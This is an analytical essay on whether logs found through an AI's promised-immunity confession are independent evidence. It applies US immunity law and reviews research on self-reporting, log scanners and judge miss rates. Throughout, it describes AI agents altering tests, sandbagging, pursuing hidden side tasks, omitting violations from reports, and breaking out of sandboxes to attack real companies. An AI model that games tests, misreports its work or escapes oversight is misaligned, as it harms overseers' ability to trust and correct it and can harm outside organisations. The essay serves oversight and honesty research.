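# Logs found through an AI's confession: do they count as independent evidence?

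## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers can train an AI system to report its own misconduct, and one way to get honest reports is to promise that nobody will use a report against the system that made it. Developers also keep automatic records of what their systems do, usually far more than anyone could read. A report can therefore lead a developer to a record that already existed but that nobody had opened. The developer has promised not to use the report but may have promised nothing about the record, which is older than the report and would be the same if the system had reported nothing. Whether the promise covers the record depends on whether the record is independent of the report, and "independent" has more than one meaning. Courts in the United States have argued over closely related problems since the nineteenth century, mostly in cases about witnesses who testified under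 immunity and police who searched unlawfully.

### A log that nobody had read

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands with little supervision. On 12 May the agent alters a test so that code that should fail it passes. The software around the agent logs the run. The developer holds 1,000,000 such logs, keeps each for 90 days, and has staff read a random 1% of them, or 10,000. Nobody reads the log from 12 May. On 3 June, after being promised that its report will not count against it, the agent confesses to altering the test and identifies the run. An engineer opens the log and finds the edit.

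If the agent had stayed silent, there would have been about a 1% chance of a human ever reading the log, and the developer would have deleted it on 10 August.

A log here is a record of an AI system's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs that software makes automatically while the system runs. A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside itself, such as run a command or save a file. The reasoning is text the model writes while working toward an answer, so a log can contain damning sentences in the model's own words. Such a log is still not a confession, because the model wrote those sentences in the course of the work and nobody had promised it anything about them.

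The example, if anything, overstates the share of logs that people review. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an automated monitor at OpenAI checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. If a run and a conversation are roughly the same unit, those alerts covered fewer than one run in ten thousand. The invented developer has no such monitor, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A real developer might well have one that had processed the log of 12 May without flagging it.

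A self-report, or confession, is a statement by an AI system that it broke an instruction, rule or expectation. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a confession is a second output, separate from the main answer, that the model produces on request and that training rewards only for honesty. These confessions concern the answer the model has just given. The agent in the example reports on a run from 22 days earlier, so the example assumes some memory that lasts between runs. This difference matters little. A confession made an hour after the run would raise the same problem, because nobody would have read the log by then either.

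The pointer is the part of a confession from which an investigator learns where to look or what to look for. Here it is the name of the run. If the agent had admitted only to altering a test at some time in the spring, the pointer would have been much weaker and the engineer's search would have been longer.

### What it means to use something against a model

The promise OpenAI describes applies only to training. During reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The main answer earns a score for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on. The confession earns a separate score for honesty, which never changes the main answer's score. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to giving the model an "anonymous tip line" through which it can turn itself in, except that it keeps whatever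 reward the bad behaviour earned.

The comparison is good but awkward here, because people who run tip lines intend to investigate the tips, and this tip is effectively not anonymous, since the developer knows exactly which model is confessing. This raises the question of what the developer may do with anything it finds. OpenAI explains that confessions are useful because firm labels of right and wrong are often missing, and that if it knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, it could penalise the violation directly. A log showing the edit of 12 May comes close to that certainty. A developer could therefore technically keep its promise by scoring the confession only for honesty, then penalise the run itself based on the log. OpenAI does not discuss this case in the post.

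Outside a training run, "against" has to cover more than a reward. A developer that has caught its agent altering tests can do at least the following to it:

- retrain it, so that the behaviour (and perhaps a good deal else) changes;
- restrict it, by taking away tools, permissions or kinds of work;
- withdraw it from service.

A model withdrawn from use is not necessarily deleted. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models when it retires them. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The company lists possible risks to AI safety and to the welfare of the models among the downsides of retirement.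 The problem of the log does not depend on whether a model can be harmed in the way a person can, which is a separate and much harder question. It requires only that a model could learn to avoid these consequences, and staying silent is one way to avoid them.

Repair is different because it isn't aimed at the agent. The developer can restore the original test, fix the code that should have failed it, check whatever else depended on that code, and warn people whom the bad code may have harmed. A promise that forbade these steps would be strange, because it would bind the developer to leave a known fault in place.

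The law separated repair from punishment long ago. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the leading case on immunity for witnesses, describes an English gambling statute of 1710 that let the loser of an illegal game sue the winner. The winner had to answer the charge and return the money, which was never properly his, but he then faced no further punishment for the game. New York's colonial legislature enacted the same rule in 1774.

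The line is less clear for a model than for a gambler. If the agent learned to alter tests because its training rewarded passing them by any means, then fixing that training looks like repair, but it also changes the agent (or its successor). Removing the agent's write access to test files both protects the codebase and restricts the agent. It seems best to count retraining, restriction and withdrawal as uses against the model even when the developer acts purely for safety, because what the agent loses by confessing depends on the consequence, whatever the developer's motive. A developer may still sometimes take such steps, but it should describe them as uses against the model when it decides what to promise.

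### Three ways to be independent

People can mean three different things when they call the log independent of the confession, and in the example it is independent in only some of these senses.

People who call the log independent evidence may mean that the confession could not have shaped its content. The log was final on 12 May, and the agent confessed on 3 June. This independence is useful because a confession can be false or muddled, or can name the wrong run, and a log from the time would expose the mistake. If the log shows the edit, the developer has learned something that the confession alone could not establish. The log in the example is independent in this sense only if the agent cannot write to the log store, because an agent that could edit its own logs might plant an entry and then confess to it.

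They may mean that the search was independent of the confession. On the facts given, it was not, because the engineer opened that one transcript out of a million only after the agent had named it. The log's age doesn't matter here, since a record can be years older than a statement and still come to light only because of it. The Supreme Court considered this kind of independence in *Murray v. United States*, where the outcome depended on what had prompted federal agents to seek a search warrant. A small change to the example would make the search independent. Suppose that a customer had complained about the faulty code on 1 June, and that the engineer had already traced the fault to the run of 12 May and was about to open the transcript when the confession came in. The log and the confession would be word for word the same, but the search would not have depended on the agent. Judging whether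 a search was independent therefore requires knowing why somebody opened the log, which can't be learned from the log itself.

The third possibility is that the confession influences how a reader interprets the log. Editing a test is often proper, because requirements change and tests can be wrong. If a transcript shows an agent changing a test's expected value and noting that the old value was out of date, the agent might be doing routine maintenance or cheating with a cover story. An engineer who has just read the confession "I altered the test so that my code would pass" will see the edit as cheating. Her judgement of the log then rests partly on the confession, even if her written finding cites only the log.

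Independence of search and independence of reading can each occur without the other. If the random 1% sample happens to include the transcript on 4 June, and the engineer who reviews it read the confession the day before, the search is independent but her reading is not. If she instead follows the pointer, pulls the log, and hands it without comment to a colleague who has never heard of the confession, his reading is independent, but he has the log only because the agent named it.

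People find "the log was already there" persuasive largely because they treat the first kind of independence as if it implied the other two. The log's date shows that the agent did not create the evidence by confessing, but not whether the confession led others to it. A model deciding whether to confess would have reason to care about the latter.

### The legal ideas, and why they are only analogies

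Lawyers use the phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" for evidence that investigators reach through their own unlawful act, such as a search without a warrant. American courts exclude this evidence as well as the direct product of the search, because otherwise the police could break the law and keep most of the benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Murray* that the exclusion stops where the connection with the unlawful search has become weak enough. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree*, a manual chapter written from the prosecution's side, states that the Supreme Court has consistently rejected a pure "but for" rule, under which any causal connection would be enough to exclude the evidence.

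The metaphor fits the running example imperfectly, since nobody did anything wrong in obtaining the agent's confession. The developer asked for it and made a promise, so immunity is the closer comparison.

Use immunity is a promise not to use a statement against the person who made it. Alone, it gives little protection, because the statement may lead to other evidence that is just as damaging. Derivative use is the use of evidence that someone obtained, directly or indirectly, through the protected statement. The federal immunity statute forbids both kinds of use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Derivative Use Immunity*, it protects compelled testimony and information "directly or indirectly derived from such testimony", but the government can still prosecute the witness with evidence that it obtained independently. (A broader promise, transactional immunity, rules out prosecution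 for the offence altogether.) The statute makes an exception for perjury and false statements, so the government can still prosecute a witness for lying under immunity. OpenAI's scheme has a rough counterpart to this exception, since only a dishonest confession is meant to lose reward.

A promise of bare use immunity would stop the developer from penalising the agent on the basis of the confession but would let the developer rely on the log of 12 May. If the promise also covers derivative use, the developer may rely on the log only if it can trace the log to a source other than the confession. OpenAI's wording, that nothing the model says in its confession is held against it during training, reads more naturally as the narrower promise, since it concerns what the model *says*. But the wording comes from a blog post about a proof of concept and was not drafted with this case in mind.

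None of this law applies directly to models. The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution provides that no person shall be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against himself. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. White*, which concerned a labour union's records, describes this privilege as personal, "applying only to natural individuals". The Court's later *Braswell v. United States* treats it as well established that corporations and other artificial entities lack the privilege, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) relied on the same line of cases in a dispute over subpoenas to a lawyer's companies. Those decisions concern organisations made up of people, and none of the courts was considering software. Still, the privilege as the Court has framed it excludes any entity that is not a natural individual, and no one is bringing a criminal case against a coding agent.

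The cases are useful because a developer that promises not to use a confession has to decide what the promise covers, and judges have spent decades deciding what a very similar promise covers while lawyers on both sides looked for gaps. Promises of this kind already exist outside OpenAI's training runs. The post *Making deals with AIs* describes a small tournament that offered models a bounty for reporting their own misalignment. Two of Google's Gemini models did so, and the organisers paid out. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) addresses the concern that a model will by default have little reason to believe a company's offer, even an honest one. A promise with an unstated exception for anything the confession leads to would not give the model more reason to believe it.

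The analogy is imperfect, and the differences do not all favour the same side. A witness under immunity testifies because a court has ordered it, whereas a developer can train a model to confess, and so may come to depend less on the model trusting any promise. But a witness can go to a judge if the government ignores the immunity, while the agent in the example has no one to complain to. The developer that made the promise also owns the log store, employs the engineer and decides whether the promise was kept.

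## What AI self-reports say and how accurately they point

The agent in the running example gives its developer the best possible pointer, the name of a single run, 22 days after the event. In the main published methods for training models to report misconduct, the model reports on work that is still in its context, which is much easier.

### Confessions on request

OpenAI's confession method begins once the model has given its ordinary answer. A system message, which is an instruction from whoever operates the model and not from the user, then asks for a report on that answer. The report has to contain:

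- every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including the implicit ones;
- an analysis of whether the answer did satisfy each of them;
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or hard judgement calls that came up along the way.

A separate reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) grades the report on whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This grade is separate from the reward for the answer.

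Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to score well on a confession, although a model could learn to fool the confession grader just as it learns to fool the one that scores its answers. If a coding problem is so hard that a real attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick scores better on average. A lie in the confession might also get past the grader half the time, but an admission scores better as long as the grader accepts admissions more than half the time, and a model that cheated on purpose can show exactly how it did it. They tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts beside its sentences, and the grader increasingly missed the errors in the answers. Over the same training, however, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly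 every failure.

For the main test, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it on datasets that differed from its training data and were meant to provoke scheming, hacking, instruction violations and hallucination. Averaged across these evaluations, the probability of a false negative was 4.4%. OpenAI defines a false negative as a case where the model fails to comply and then does not confess, so as worded the 4.4% is a share of all cases, not only of those where the model misbehaved. The model would therefore have left 8.8% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

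The opposite error is a false confession, in which the model complied but reports that it did not. OpenAI gives no average rate for false confessions, but Barak and colleagues report that when the bad behaviour had not occurred, the model mostly denied it or did not mention it, even before any confession training.

Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. Deliberate violations produced better confessions, since a model cannot report an error it never noticed. This is reassuring for a developer who mainly worries about deliberate cheating. But OpenAI chose its evaluations to provoke bad behaviour in the answer, which is different from giving the model a strong reason to hide it afterwards.

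### Reports during the act and under questioning

An agent can also report while it is still misbehaving. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to call a tool named report_scheming whenever they covertly misbehaved. The researchers first ran each model in 45 synthetic environments, giving it a user's task and instructions to pursue a hidden side task. A labeller that knew the full instructions identified every tool call that served the side task, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool beside each one. They then fine-tuned each model on about 400 contrasting pairs of runs.

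The 15 test environments came from three existing benchmarks and covered programming, system administration and simulated office work, with runs about twice as long as those in training. The rate at which the hidden task succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, at least, the fall seems to come from reporting and not from better behaviour, since the model was about as likely to complete the hidden task after training as before. False reports on innocent runs were close to zero. The habit of reporting also carried over to a simulated company inbox in which nobody had told the model to misbehave.

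The tool compared best with a second model watching from outside when each action looked normal on its own. Lee and colleagues give as examples a backdoor in generated code and an agent that kept preferring expensive flights. In cases like these, a person could open the right log and see nothing wrong.

In the ICLR paper *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit small errors, then tested whether it would admit larger ones. They made 770 training examples from 385 school-level questions, using each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, a user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They then gave the fine-tuned model four much longer tasks, each with a hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one, the model was to book flights on a single airline although they cost far more.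 In another, it posed as a tutor and steered a student towards a particular website.

The researchers questioned the fine-tuned model after the task without hinting at what the task had been, and it admitted to having a hidden objective almost every time. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the questioning caught with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. False admissions occurred in 0–1% of cases.

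The content of the admissions was patchier. The researchers split each hidden objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten repeated interrogations. Depending on the task, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, and none from the original model. In one published exchange from the website task, the model admits that it was promoting a specific outside site and that the site needed more than 5,000 visitors a day, but it does not give the address. An investigator searching logs would want the address most, because it is the only one of these details that a text search could find.

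The questioning revealed what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. Li and colleagues report that models completed the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, so an honest admission can lead to a log in which the model never completed the forbidden act.

### Reports inside a log and reports about another log

Each of these methods produces a report inside the transcript it concerns or directly after it. If a developer keeps the report with the log, software can search 1,000,000 logs and list every one that contains a call to the reporting tool or a confession with a failed objective, without anyone reading them. This search is so quick that it is easy to overlook, but the engineer still opens the log because of the report.

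The agent that confesses on 3 June to something it did on 12 May is much worse placed to be accurate than one that confesses immediately. Barak and colleagues point out that a model confessing straight after its answer can draw on all the internal processing behind that answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, though they have not yet measured how much this helps. By 3 June, in a new run, that processing is gone. Unless something carries information from one run to the next, the model has no information that the 12 May run happened.

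The developer could show the model the old log and ask about it. Li and colleagues tried something similar when they asked the fine-tuned model about runs that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. Detection dropped a little, and the recovery of details dropped more. But a model used this way gives a second reading of a log that someone has already found, so it can't lead anyone to an undiscovered log.

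A model that has neither the log nor any memory of the run can rely only on a general idea of how it tends to behave, and that idea appears to be inaccurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes tests in which models predicted their own behaviour from an abstract description of a situation. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when the question was direct and 0.22 with the best of the indirect questions. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, and the little information their predictions did contain seemed to be about AI assistants in general. If a model with no memory of its runs admits that it sometimes alters tests, the developer therefore learns little that they could not have guessed.

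### How precise a pointer can be

Pointers in later reports can differ a great deal in how far they narrow the search. For the altered test, they might look like this:

| Precision | What the agent reports | What the engineer still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Exact run | The identifier of the run of 12 May | Whether the log bears the confession out |
| Time window | It did something wrong in the second week of May | Which run, and what it did |
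| Type of conduct | It has altered tests so that its code would pass | Which runs, and when |
| Bare admission | It has broken rules in its work | Everything |

A self-report can fit more than one row, and one that gives both a type of conduct and a week may be nearly as useful as one that gives an identifier. Reports made through the reporting tool are more precise than the top row, because each marks the exact step at which the agent misbehaved. How much reading each level of precision saves depends on the size of the log store and the tools for searching it.

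How useful an admission is for finding logs depends on whether someone can search for the conduct it describes. Software can list every run that changed a test file, but it is much harder to list every run in which an agent gave a user a misleadingly cheerful account of its progress, even though the admission might be just as specific.

How plainly a model admits bad behaviour is separate from how precisely it locates it. Barak and colleagues had a judge model grade confessions by plainness. The top grade was for confessions stating that the model had failed an objective because of the bad behaviour. The lower grades, in descending order, were for confessions that mentioned the behaviour elsewhere in the report, were unsure whether it had happened, left it out, or denied it. Training mostly moved confessions from "unsure" to the top grade. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means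 doing badly on purpose, where the confessions appeared to get worse. On inspection, most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not add that it was trying to stay below 50%, the score above which, according to its instructions, it would not be deployed. A developer relying on that report would find the wrong answers but would take them for honest mistakes.

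The confession format's designers acknowledge a related weakness. Because the report follows a fixed structure, a model may answer truthfully about everything the structure covers and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

### Comparing reports with logs

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' own accounts with records of what the agents did. None tests a confession about an earlier run. Most examine ordinary end-of-task summaries, which the agents wrote without confession training or any promise about how a developer would use them. The studies are still useful here because they measure what agents leave out by default and how reliable their admissions are.

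By default, agents usually don't disclose what they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review, then checked the transcripts to see which files the models had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had left some files unopened. It disclosed this in 152 of those runs, or about one in five. In the rest, it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

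Confusion can't explain every missed confession. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. They identified violations from audit logs and the server's state, ignoring what the agents wrote. When the rule was in an internal document and the harness pressed the agent to finish, 98.3% of the violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of 98 such violations that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents' final reports still often omitted the violation. OpenAI's finding that missed confessions come mostly from confusion may therefore hold only for models that have been asked, and perhaps trained, to confess.

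Summaries also leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final messages with tool-call logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report four claims, and on average a report referred to about 9% of the actions. When an agent had departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. (The language model they used to judge whether individual claims were true agreed poorly with human coding, so they drew no conclusion about how many claims were false.)

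This matters for later confessions, because an agent's memory between runs may consist of little more than its own notes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent resuming work in a fresh session depends on records of what came before. If the agent in the example kept only a summary like those in the coding sessions, the altered test would probably not be in it, especially as such summaries tend to obscure this sort of departure from a plan. The agent could then be willing to confess on 3 June but have no record of what it did.

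When agents admit failure, the logs tend to support them. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record, and all nine reports that did conflict claimed success. We would expect this pattern if agents gain by looking successful. But the sample is small. If one in ten admissions were false, a sample of 21 would still contain no false ones about 11% of the time. The agents were also admitting to unfinished work, not misconduct, and nobody had rewarded them for admitting anything.

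Yang and colleagues studied admissions more directly by collecting 395 claims that coding agents made about their work and then withdrew or corrected when a user challenged them. The records were good enough to classify what had been wrong in 339 cases. In the other 56, or one in seven, the records did not establish the state of the work at the time, so the log could not show whether the claim had been wrong, even though the agent had conceded that it was.

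Some of the errors they classified would send someone checking them to the wrong place. In 13 claims the agent credited real work to the wrong object, and in 12 to the wrong version of something. One agent reported that a fix was in a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. The agent had made the fix, but anyone who looked for it in that pull request would not have found it.

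### What a bad pointer costs

When an agent's confession points to the wrong run, the engineer can quickly check the log and find nothing. Deciding what to do next is harder. The agent may have named the wrong run, confessed to something it was told to do but never managed, confessed to something that never happened, or acted in a way the log doesn't capture. The engineer can stop, and perhaps leave real damage unrepaired, or widen the search even though the only check of the confession so far found nothing to support it.

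A lie detector would help a developer judge a confession, but current ones are not good enough. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on models they had trained to hide something. For the three detectors that rely on a model's internal activity or its answer probabilities, median accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning exposed their deception. They add that even an honest model might have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. For now the log is the main check on the confession, which is one reason a developer will want to open it.

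When misconduct is rare, even a low false-confession rate can make most confessions false. Li and colleagues gave the model a hidden objective in half of their test runs, so a false-confession rate of 1% hardly affected their results. But suppose that 1,000 of a developer's 1,000,000 runs contain misconduct, and that the agent confesses to 950 of these and falsely confesses in 1% of the clean runs. It would make 9,990 false confessions, and only about 9% of all its confessions would be true. At a false-confession rate of 0.1%, about half would be true. A developer that plans to open a log for every confession therefore needs a much more precise estimate of this rate than the published tests can provide.

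A vague pointer makes an engineer read more logs, which can reveal more misconduct. If she knows only that something went wrong in the second week of May, she will open many logs that have nothing to do with the altered test, and some of them may show other misconduct. A precise but wrong pointer can also lead her to something the agent didn't confess. Suppose the agent misremembers and names a run of 13 May, and the log of that run shows it deleting files it had no permission to touch. The agent never confessed to the deletion, but the engineer found it only because she followed the confession.

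## The cost of searching AI logs and what a pointer saves

Apart from any effect on how the engineer reads the log of 12 May, the agent's confession helps mostly by saving her a search. The value of that help depends heavily on how hard the log would have been to find. If she could have found it in an afternoon, the confession gave the developer very little, and it is nearly right to say "the log was already there". If the search would have taken years, or nobody would have known what to search for, the log was of no use to the developer until the agent confessed.

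### Reading at random

The simplest search is to read logs in random order until one shows misconduct. Suppose that k of the N logs are relevant, meaning that they show misconduct. They split the other N − k logs into k + 1 stretches, which are equally long on average. The engineer reads the first stretch and then the first relevant log, so on average she reads (N − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(k + 1) logs.

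In the running example, N is 1,000,000 and k is 1, so she would read about 500,000 logs on average. At five minutes a log, that would take her about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

Random reading is much better at finding repeated behaviour than a single incident. If the agent had altered tests in 50 runs, the engineer would reach one of them after about 19,600 logs on average, and the 10,000 logs that staff already read would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. A developer who reads a modest sample of logs can therefore know fairly well what its agents often do, but will probably miss something that one of them did only once.

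A developer can also sample some kinds of runs more heavily than others. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest reading more of the runs that look odd from the outside, such as successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut. An agent that changes the test instead of fixing the code might well finish early. Sampling this way would improve the developer's chances of finding such a run, though nobody could say in advance by how much.

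One way to measure a pointer is in bits of information, each of which halves the number of logs to search. A pointer that narrows N logs to k supplies log₂(N/k) bits. The table applies this to the log of 12 May, assuming that runs arrive evenly over the 90 days and that 2% of them (an invented figure) change a test file.

| What the agent reports | Logs left to search | Average reads to reach the right one | Bits supplied |
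|---|---|---|---|
| It has broken rules | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| It did something wrong in the second week of May | 78,000 | 39,000 | 3.7 |
| It altered a test | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5.6 |
| It altered a test in the second week of May | 1,560 | 780 | 9.3 |
| The identifier of the run | 1 | 1 | 19.9 |

An agent that remembers only the week and the kind of misconduct supplies fewer than half the bits that an identifier would, but this still cuts the engineer's reading from 20 years to about 65 hours. "It altered a test" supplies 5.6 bits only because software can list the runs that changed a test file. Without that list, the engineer would have to read half a million logs.

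### Rules and model judges

Dubois and colleagues call any automated method of detecting patterns in logs a scanner. The cheapest kind to run searches for fixed words or commands. In their worked example, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out how often models had refused to carry out cybersecurity exercises. The search found a few refusals, but when they read transcripts themselves, they found other clear refusals that contained none of these phrases, because different models refuse in different words.

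A rule that matches actions works better than one that matches wording. An agent can describe an altered test in many ways, but it usually has to write to the test file, and searching for that write takes almost no effort. In the running example, the search would return the run of 12 May and about 20,000 others, most of them presumably routine maintenance, and someone would still have to tell them apart.

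A language model can do some of this reading. The developer writes a rubric describing in ordinary language what counts as a match, and the model applies it to each log. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this with logs from 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, using a log-analysis tool called Docent on four of them. They checked samples of the flagged logs by hand. On three benchmarks, the precision (the share of flags that were correct) was 0.87, 1.00 and 0.94, in samples of 49, 31 and 36.

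These figures are good, but they probably overstate how well the judge would do in a search for rare misconduct. The rubrics that Kapoor and colleagues checked covered common behaviour, such as failing to follow an instruction or double-checking a result. On one of the benchmarks, the judge flagged an instruction violation in two-thirds of the failed runs. As with false confessions, the same error rate would mean much lower precision if the behaviour were rare. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many matches the judge missed, because finding misses means reading long, unflagged transcripts.

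Their figures do allow a rough estimate of cost. The 21,730 runs produced 2.5 billion tokens (the pieces of text by which developers charge for models), or about 115,000 tokens a run. Kapoor and colleagues list prices from September 2025. For a developer with 1,000,000 logs of that length, reading each one once would have cost about:

- $11,500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash;
- $144,000 with GPT-5;
- $1.7 million with Claude Opus 4.1.

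The estimate leaves out the cost of the judge's output and of any second reading, but it may count some text several times, since an agent often resends its earlier context with each new step. Prices also change quickly. Even with a generous allowance for error, the cheaper judges cost far less than 20 years of an engineer's time.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, address the objection that having the best models read million-token logs several times can cost too much. They reply that the judge reads the whole log only a few times, while the rubric is being refined, and that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This reply is convincing for a benchmark, where the alternative is to pay for more runs, but weaker for a store of a million logs that the developer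 has already paid for, where the alternative is to read nothing.

For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to worry most about misses. A person can quickly check whether a flagged log really shows an agent deleting a database, so false alarms waste little time, but a miss leaves the deletion undiscovered.

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) measured how often AI judges missed misconduct very like that of 12 May. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by changing the tests. They told each judge to look for cheating, specified that modifying tests was unacceptable, and set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the clean runs. At that threshold, GPT-4o-mini caught none of the cheating, GPT-4.1 caught 36%, GPT-5.4-nano 71%, and GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning 86%.

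A developer that ran every log through the best of these judges would have an 86% chance of flagging the run of 12 May, but would also flag about 50,000 clean runs. The engineer would reach the right one after about 25,000 logs on average, which is about a year's work.

Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling the logs that a scanner did not flag, since otherwise nobody knows what it missed. This is sound advice for behaviour that turns up regularly, but it hardly helps with a single run. If the judge missed the log of 12 May, it is one of about 950,000 unflagged logs, and a sample of 10,000 would again have about a 1% chance of finding it.

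### Misconduct that nobody has described

Someone also has to think of the misconduct before a rubric can cover it. Zhong and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents have to fix known faults in real software. Some agents had run a standard command that prints a project's history, found the official fix there and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit.

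Their own tool, Hodoscope, tries to find misconduct without a description. It compares groups of runs, such as several models working on the same benchmark, on the theory that cheating is usually more common in some groups than in others. Software breaks each run into single actions. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, leaving out the details of the particular task, and the tool places the summaries on a two-dimensional map with similar actions close together. For each group g, it computes at every point p

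Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f over the other groups at p),

where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. A high value means that this group does something there that the others mostly do not. The tool ranks actions for a person to read, favouring high values while also spreading the choices across the map. It makes no judgement about whether an action is wrong.

The researchers tested it on three sets of runs that contained cheating and counted how many actions a reviewer would examine before reaching the first clear case. The averages were 1, 4 and 3, compared with 6, 91 and 29 for random reading, so the tool cut the work by a factor of 6 to 23. The figure of 91 comes from ImpossibleBench, where cheating made up 1.1% of the actions, and it almost exactly matches the formula for random reading. One of the three cases, on a benchmark called Commit0, was new. Agents had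 been recovering deleted code from the project's history, and when the maintainers blocked this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Hodoscope would help little with the log of 12 May. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misconduct may not form a visible cluster if it occurs in only one run, and that it does not stand out if it is equally common in every group. The tool is for finding habits that nobody has thought of. An isolated act of an equally unexpected kind remains very hard to find by any of these methods, and a confession could save the most searching in such cases.

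### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and it reported the result in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

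Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On the first day, 23 July, it found transcripts suggesting that a model had done so, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, spanning six runs in total, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest was in April. In each incident the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

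Four of the six runs belong to one incident. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

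With 6 relevant logs among 141,006, someone reading in random order would have had to read 141,007/7, or about 20,144 logs, on average to find the first. A random sample of 1,000 would have contained at least one of the six about 4% of the time. A pointer that narrowed the search to those six would have supplied about 14.5 bits of information.

Anthropic had no such pointer. It had another company's disclosure, not a model's confession, and the disclosure was about models other than Anthropic's and identified none of Anthropic's runs. It suggested looking for a model that had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, but Anthropic had to find the relevant runs with its own tools. The company does not describe its method, but if it covered all 141,006 runs in two days, it averaged one every 1.2 seconds, so software must have done nearly all of the reading.

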